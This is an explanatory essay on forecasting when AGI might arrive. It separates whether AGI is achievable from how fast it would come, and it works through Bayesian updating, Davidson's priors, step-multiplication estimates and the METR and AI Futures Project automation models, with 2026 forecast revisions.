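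Lijo places the burden of proof on those who call AGI inevitable. An Astral Codex Ten commenter places it on skeptics, who would have to explain why progress should stop now. Neither rule helps forecasters much, because they have to give a probability even if nobody has proved anything.

### From "nobody has a roadmap" to "the chance is negligible"

An exchange in autumn 2026 shows this step. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) consider whether AI systems that do AI research could compress years of progress into months. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. They report that AI did 1% of Anthropic's R&D work largely on its own in March 2026, with people giving only broad oversight, and 26% by August. Extending METR's trend, they tentatively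 suggest that AI will be able to carry out research projects lasting months by mid-2028.

Their mechanism is a feedback loop in which better AI does more and better research, which produces better AI. They model it, once automation is complete, with an equation for the quality of AI software, A:

dA/dt = c × A^(1 + λ − β)

Here c is a constant, λ measures how much extra research labor speeds up progress, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. If λ is greater than β, progress accelerates. Averaging estimates from three areas of AI research gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of A takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

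The result depends heavily on uncertain numbers. If λ were 0.81, each doubling would take about 15% longer than the last, and nine doublings would take more than six years. The ratio of λ to β would then be 0.8, which is within the 90% credible interval for two of the three areas. The data also come from years of rapid growth in computing power, which Chan and colleagues say could make research labor look more productive than it was. They acknowledge that the evidence is mixed on whether a shortage of computing power would stop the loop, and that there are no empirical data on which tasks will resist automation.

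In *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, the philosophers and computer scientists Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026) reply that the expectation that AGI will arrive soon is "baseless". They describe the paper they are answering as predicting full automation by 2028, but it says only that full automation within a few years "should be taken seriously". One of its authors, Jack Clark of Anthropic, made a bolder forecast in May in *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026), putting the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more.

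Hattiangadi and colleagues are most persuasive about obstacles nobody has thought of. A list of known bottlenecks can't include a breakthrough in cognitive science that researchers don't yet know they need. If AGI requires one, faster coding and more experiments might improve today's systems for years without producing AGI. They are also right that Chan and colleagues' paper doesn't specify how AI research would have to progress to cause an intelligence explosion. The paper itself leaves a precise definition of the term to future work.

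From this, Hattiangadi and colleagues conclude that imminent AGI is "highly uncertain", which is fair. But a few paragraphs later they call it "pure speculation" and say that the chance of an AI catastrophe, which they think depends on AGI arriving soon, must be "vanishingly slim". They base the move from uncertain to negligible on the lack of a roadmap. They argue that nobody knows how to build AGI, since anyone who knew would have done it already.

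Engineers can know how to build something without having built it yet, as with the ITER fusion reactor, which they are still assembling. More importantly, inventors often succeed without a roadmap. Leo Szilard had no roadmap for a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, yet a working reactor followed nine years later. Fusion researchers had a plan with dates in 1976 and are still working. The lack of a roadmap is therefore a reason to spread a forecast over more years, including some early ones.

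Hattiangadi and colleagues also ask why machines should be able to work out how to build AGI if their makers can't. Machines already find things their makers don't know, as Claude did with the Riemann hypothesis, and this partly answers the question. But a new concept of intelligence might be much harder to recognize as correct than a proof, which a computer can check. Recent models failed to design tests that METR found useful, which suggests that they still lack some of the judgment this work would need.

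Chan and colleagues have a better answer. Their argument doesn't require anyone to know where the research will lead. It relies on how fast AI is taking over research, which is mostly digital and often has clear measures of success. They estimate that OpenAI could already run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's. So many researchers could try a great many ideas without a plan to follow. But they might all share the same blind spots, in which case 20 million would do little better than one.

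Assigning AGI a negligible probability would require much stronger evidence than either side has. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance by 2032 if current methods lack no essential idea. To lower the overall chance to 1 in 1,000, the forecaster must be at least 99.75% sure that an essential idea is missing, and also nearly certain that neither people nor machines will find it in time. Hattiangadi and colleagues give good reasons to think that one might be missing. But if the forecaster were only 50% sure that one is missing, the chance of AGI by 2032 would still be at least 20%.

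## How the two questions combine in a forecast

Every forecast of AGI by a given year depends on whether people can build AGI at all and on how quickly they will do it if they can. The simplest way to combine the two is:

P(AGI within T years) = p × (1 − (1 − h)^T)

Here p is the probability that AGI is achievable, however long it takes. The hazard rate h is the chance that people build AGI in a given year, if it is achievable and they have not already built it. The chance of a year without AGI is then 1 − h, and the chance of T such years in a row is (1 − h)^T. Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance that AGI arrives within T years if it is achievable. Multiplying the result by p accounts for the possibility that it is not.

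Real hazard rates change from year to year. A forecaster can allow for this by using a different h for each year and multiplying the 1 − h terms together, but a constant rate is enough to show how p and h interact.

### Anna and Ben

Anna and Ben are two invented forecasters. Anna is 99% sure that AGI is achievable, but she thinks people have only a 1% chance of building it in any one year. Ben is 70% sure that AGI is achievable, but he thinks that if it is, the yearly chance is 10%.

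| | Anna (p = 99%, h = 1%) | Ben (p = 70%, h = 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| AGI within 10 years | 9.5% | 46% |
| Within 25 years | 22% | 65% |
| Within 100 years | 63% | 70% |
| Within 200 years | 86% | 70% |
| Ever | 99% | 70% |
| Time until the chance reaches 50% | 70 years | 12 years |

Anna is more confident than Ben that AGI is achievable, but her probability that it will arrive within ten years is only a fifth of his. Her probability stays below his for any deadline up to about 122 years away. Either of them could therefore look like the skeptic in a poll, depending on whether the question was about the next decade or about whether AGI will ever exist.

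The question of principle is only one part of p. Ben's 30% doubt might consist of a 5% chance that AGI is impossible in principle and a 25% chance that it is possible but will never be built. If someone proved to him that AGI is possible in principle, his p would rise from 70% to about 74% and his ten-year forecast from 46% to 48%. If he instead learned that the yearly chance was 5%, his forecast would drop to 28%. For most people who already think AGI is probably possible, further argument about whether it is possible in principle will hardly change a ten-year forecast.

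### What a decade without AGI should teach them

Suppose ten years pass and nobody builds AGI. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, each forecaster's new p is:

new p = p(1 − h)^T / (p(1 − h)^T + 1 − p)

For Ben this is 0.244 / (0.244 + 0.3), or about 45%. Anna's p falls only from 99% to 98.9%. If the wait continues, the gap widens:

| Years without AGI | Anna's p | Anna's forecast for the next ten years | Ben's p | Ben's forecast for the next ten years |
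|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 9.5% | 70% | 46% |
| 10 | 98.9% | 9.5% | 45% | 29% |
| 20 | 98.8% | 9.4% | 22% | 14% |
| 30 | 98.7% | 9.4% | 9% | 6% |

If AGI is unachievable, ten years will certainly pass without it. If it is achievable, Ben put the chance of ten years without it at only 35%, while Anna put it at 90%. Ten years without AGI are therefore strong evidence for Ben's doubts but should barely change Anna's view. Delay is evidence against possibility only for people who expected success by now. Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that machines would do any human work within twenty years, so he had good reason to reconsider in 1985. David Chalmers argued in 2010 for AI within centuries, so he has no such reason yet.

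Even Ben may not need to lose so much confidence, because he could have been wrong about h instead of p. Suppose he had divided his 70% equally between yearly chances of 10% and 1%. After ten years without AGI, the probability of the faster case would fall from 35% to 17%, but his p would fall only to 59%, so he would mostly have learned that AGI is harder than he had hoped.

The formula also assumes that Ben learned nothing from the decade except that AGI did not arrive. But AI systems might have made other progress in those years, such as solving famous problems, that he considers three times as likely if AGI is achievable as if it is not. That would triple his odds and bring his p back to 71%, almost where it started.

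### Davidson's rule for learning from failure

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, used this kind of updating to make a forecast. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and who learns each year only how much researchers have put into the field and that there is still no AGI. By AGI, Davidson meant programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

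Davidson began with a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. After 64 years without AGI, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the next year and about 20% by 2036. But the same rule would have given researchers a 50% chance in their first year and 91% in their first ten, which is absurd for such an ambitious project. Davidson therefore used a more general rule:

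chance of success in the next year = 1 / (N + n/v)

Here 1/N is the chance of success in the first year, n is the number of years that have failed so far, and v controls how quickly failures reduce the chance. Laplace's rule sets N to 2 and v to 1. Davidson preferred an N of about 300, which gives a 1 in 364 chance of success in the next year after 64 failures, and about a 4% chance of success by 2036. Unlike Anna's and Ben's hazard rates, this one falls every year, because each failure is evidence that the problem is harder than previously estimated.

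He chose N by comparing AGI with other ambitious projects, including 11 scientific and technological efforts that took a median of 75 years. He called these arguments fairly weak and thought any N from 100 to 1,000 was reasonable. He also tried counting researchers' work or computing power instead of years. Both were growing quickly, so more attempts would fit in before 2036, and the chance of AGI by then rose to 8% and 15% respectively. His overall estimate was 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100.

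Left alone, the rule implies that AGI will arrive eventually if people keep trying. Davidson therefore gave some probability to AGI being impossible, meaning that no amount of research would produce it. His overall estimate started this at 10%. To see how much it mattered, he also tried 20%, counting attempts in years:

| Chance of success in the first year | AGI by 2036, ignoring impossibility | AGI by 2036, starting with 20% on "impossible" | Probability of "impossible" by 2020 |
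|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5% | 1.2% | 21% |
| 1 in 300 | 4.2% | 3.2% | 23% |
| 1 in 100 | 8.9% | 6.3% | 29% |
| 1 in 20 | 16% | 7.7% | 52% |
| 1 in 10 | 18% | 5.9% | 67% |

The top row resembles Anna and the bottom row resembles Ben. Someone who was very hopeful in 1956 should have thought by 2020 that AGI had a two-thirds chance of being impossible, and would have given a lower forecast for 2036 than someone who had been less hopeful. Davidson found such a large shift implausible and took it as a strong reason to reject starting chances above 1 in 20. He therefore used his judgment about p to limit h instead of estimating the two numbers separately.

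A reader commenting on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a guide to Davidson's method, called the method useless because research has no clear-cut "first trial". Davidson had anticipated this objection, arguing that his results depend on the numbers he put in, not on treating research as repeated trials, which is only a convenient way to produce a spread of dates.

A more serious limitation is that Davidson deliberately left out evidence about how close researchers are to AGI. He calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, his 8% for 2036 would fall to 4.6%. It had not, but a forecast made today should also account for what AI systems learned to do in those years. The method is more useful for checking a common skeptical argument, because Davidson found that decades of failure can't by themselves justify a very low forecast. Someone who gave AGI a 1% chance by 2036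 must have expected from the start that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

### Multiplying the steps that AGI requires

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, broke the path to transformative AGI into steps and estimated the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones had succeeded. Their milestone is much harder to reach than AGI. It requires machines that can do nearly all human work, including physical work, for $25 an hour or less, and manufacturers that can supply them in huge numbers.

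| Step | Chance by 2043, given the steps above | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers find algorithms that could learn nearly any human task | 60% | 60% |
| The systems can learn those tasks fast enough | 40% | 24% |
| Running them costs no more than $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Manufacturers make good, cheap robots | 60% | 2.3% |
| Industry greatly expands the supply of chips and power | 46% | 1.1% |
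| No regulation, war, pandemic, depression or delay caused by AI gets in the way | 38% | 0.4% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's forecast has no separate step for whether AGI is possible in principle. Any doubt about that is included in the 40% chance that researchers will not find the algorithms by 2043, most of which reflects the chance that they will need more time. The 0.4% estimate for transformative AGI by 2043 is therefore almost no evidence about whether AGI is possible in principle. It also allows for AGI before 2043 that is not transformative, since Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect early AGI to be expensive and uneven.

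The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano objected that they had treated too many conditions as necessary. He compared their method to estimating how often the sum of five random quantities is above average by requiring each of the five to be above average. The sum is above average half the time, but all five are above average only one time in 32. Similarly, very efficient algorithms could make up for expensive chips, and machines that automate research could then solve the problems of robotics.

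Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they had multiplied conditional probabilities, each of which already assumes success in the earlier steps. That method is valid, but such probabilities are hard to estimate. In a world that already has human-level algorithms, fast learning and cheap robots, investors would be eager to build more chip factories. A forecaster who pictures today's industry when estimating the chance of that expansion will give too low a number, and such errors multiply across steps. If ten steps each have a true chance of 80% and the forecaster puts each at 60%, the product falls from 11% to 0.6%.

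The list also includes five possible setbacks but no events that could speed progress. A race between governments, a flood of investment, or an expensive AGI that makes scientific breakthroughs could each bring the milestone forward. If three such surprises each had an independent 5% chance of being enough on its own, the total would rise from 0.4% to more than 14%. Even at 1% each, it would be about 3%. Nobody knows the right figures, but the forecast is weak support for saying "less than 1%" if adding three unlikely events can raise it thirtyfold.

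### Models that extrapolate AI research

Two models from the past year estimate when AI will take over the work of developing AI. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) is the easier to follow, with only eight parameters. Its author, Thomas Kwa, assumes that the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, f, rises along an S-shaped curve:

f = 1 / (1 + (E₅₀/E)^v)

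Here E is effective compute, or computing power multiplied by software efficiency, and E₅₀ is the amount at which AI can do half the tasks. The parameter v sets how quickly f, the share of tasks AI can do, rises with E. People do the remaining tasks, so research speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − f), which is 2 when AI does half the tasks and 100 when it does 99%. Faster research improves the software, which raises E further.

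Kwa assumed that in January 2026 AI could do between a quarter and a half of the tasks, software efficiency was growing fivefold a year, and computing power was growing 2.6-fold a year. The two growth rates together make effective compute grow 13-fold a year. Within his range for v, going from 50% to 99% automation requires between a thousand and 240 million times more effective compute, which would take between 2.7 and 7.5 years at that steady rate. Kwa's full model, which also allows for faster research, diminishing returns and slower growth in computing power after 2029, gives a median of late 2032.

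The other model comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The model has 33 parameters, and METR found that one of them, which sets whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, could move the result from 2028 to 2049.

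*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a simpler method based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast, that uplift minus 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in spring 2028. If the starting uplift was instead 1.04, which he treats as roughly a lower bound, the date moves to spring 2030.

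Neither model includes a p. An S-shaped curve that approaches 100% will pass 99% at some level of effective compute, and an exponential will pass any number, so both models are certain to reach the milestone if the inputs keep growing. In the AI Futures Model, the curve for coding tasks levels off at 105% by default so that it will pass 100%. Lifland and colleagues explain that it would be unrealistic for people always to remain better at some important coding tasks. That is a reasonable assumption about coding, but anyone who extends it to every cognitive task has to rely on the theoretical arguments about brains and computers.

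Forecasters can add their own p. Kwa expects every sensible model to put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 if progress doesn't stall and nobody deliberately slows it. Someone who sees a 20% chance that progress will stall for good before AI can do 99% of the research would lower Kwa's 50% chance of reaching that level by late 2032 to 40%. Brendan Halstead makes a similar correction by judgment. The AI Futures Model gave him a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, which he lowered to 60% and 80% because the model seemed too confident.

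Nobody has properly tested either model on past data. Kwa says a test may not be feasible, because AI did very little AI research before 2025 and he mainly wants to predict the effect of automation.

### How forecasts moved in 2026

Newspapers often report these forecasts as dates for "AGI", but they are about different milestones:

| Published | Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
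| February 2026 | Thomas Kwa | AI does 99% of AI research | Median of late 2032 |
| April 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| April 2026 | Eli Lifland | Automated Coder | Median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Brendan Halstead | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo | AI more competent than any human expert, after an intelligence explosion | More than 50% before 2029 |
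| November 2026 | Ege Erdil | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

The April changes come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The November figures come from *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), which introduces a podcast debate between Kokotajlo and Erdil. The milestone closest to AGI in the April update is "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a higher standard than matching people in general. Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their medians for it earlier by about a year and a half.

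Many readers of the scenario *AI 2027* (2025) thought that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues expected AGI in 2027. They later explained that 2027 was the single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. A forecaster's most likely year can be far from the median. Ben's most likely year for AGI, for example, is always the next one, with a 7% chance, but his median is 12 years away. The AI Futures Project's forecasts have also moved both later and earlier. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than its earlier model had. The April update reversed part of that delay, and the August update moved the dates slightly earlier again.

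In August, Kokotajlo found that extrapolating from uplift, time horizons and AI companies' revenue gave almost the same date each time. A fourth method, comparing the pace of events with *AI 2027*, agreed fairly well. Events had moved at about 70% to 90% of the speed the scenario described, and at 75% the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. This agreement is some reason for confidence, but less than four independent methods would provide, because he supplied many of the inputs himself and every method assumes that recent growth will continue.

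In March, Ajeya Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she had also been too cautious. In January she had predicted that the best AI system at the end of 2026 would have a 50% time horizon of about 24 hours on METR's software tasks, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40 hours. In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The previous leader, released two and a half months earlier, had managed about five. The new estimate was very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. But the model had succeeded at least once on 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours, and Cotra raised her forecast for the end of the year to more than 100 hours.

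Her March forecast may have been too high. Reports of METR's November results put the best models' time horizon at about a working week. If that means 40 hours, it is at the top of her January range but less than half of her March forecast. The comparison is rough because METR used a newer set of tasks.

Cotra also suggested why long horizons might matter less than they seem to. Very few jobs inherently take a year, since a team can usually divide them into pieces of a few weeks each. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, a group of them might handle projects of any size. She thinks this probably won't work completely, because dividing up a six-month project well could itself take two months. But if it mostly works, AI will run large projects earlier than predicted by forecasters who wait for a horizon of several years.

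Other forecasters made the same kind of mistake as Cotra did in January. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did so by less. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

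Nearly all this evidence is about speed, so it mainly supports raising h in the near future. It also raises p a little, because rapid progress at many different tasks is more likely if AGI is achievable than if some permanent obstacle prevents it. Someone who already put p at 99% can barely raise it, but could still double or triple their probability of AGI within ten years.

### Which decisions depend on which number

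Very few practical decisions depend on p alone. Most depend on the chance that AGI arrives before a particular plan has paid off or a particular precaution is ready:

| Decision | Chance that matters | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to start now on regulations that take five years to write | AGI within 5 years | 5% | 29% |
| Whether to train for a job that AGI could do, if the training pays off over ten years | Within 10 years | 9.5% | 46% |
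| Whether to build a power station that will run for forty years | Within 40 years | 33% | 69% |
| Whether a plan meant to last for centuries should allow for AGI | Ever | 99% | 70% |

Ben has more reason than Anna to hurry with the regulations, while Anna has more reason to allow for AGI in the plan for later centuries. Someone who heard only that Anna is "more confident in AGI" would wrongly conclude that she has more reason to hurry.

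People who disagree about the numbers can still agree about what to do. Suppose a safeguard would prevent a loss 20 times its cost if AGI arrived within ten years. It is worth buying if the chance of AGI arriving by then is above 5%, so both Anna and Ben should buy it. If the loss were only five times the cost, the chance would have to be above 20%, and only Ben should buy it.

Patel reports that Erdil and Kokotajlo similarly agreed that society needs a workable plan whether the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 is 20% or more than 50%. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a forum post, likewise concludes that AI risk justifies precautions and urgent research. This reasoning works well for measures that require little sacrifice, such as research and planning. But a measure that requires a very large sacrifice, such as stopping AI development worldwide for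 years, might be worthwhile at 50% and not at 20%.

People who use a forecast need to know what it assumes. Since August, the AI Futures Project has forecast what will happen if developers go as fast as is technically feasible. That suits a legislature deciding whether to slow them down, because a forecast that already included the slowdown would make the problem look less urgent. A pension fund needs a forecast that allows for laws, wars and recessions. The relevant milestone also depends on the user. A programmer choosing a career should care more about the Automated Coder milestone than about AGI, and a surgeon needs a forecast for robotics as well as AI.

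People who pay for AGI research care about both p and h. Ben would expect a 61% chance of success over twenty years and Anna 18%, even though she is almost certain that success is possible. Ben can also set a sensible stopping rule, because if twenty years pass without AGI, his p will have fallen to 22% and he may decide to spend the money on something else. Anna's p will still be nearly 99%, so if she gives up, it will be because the wait is too long for her rather than because she has come to doubt that AGI can be built.
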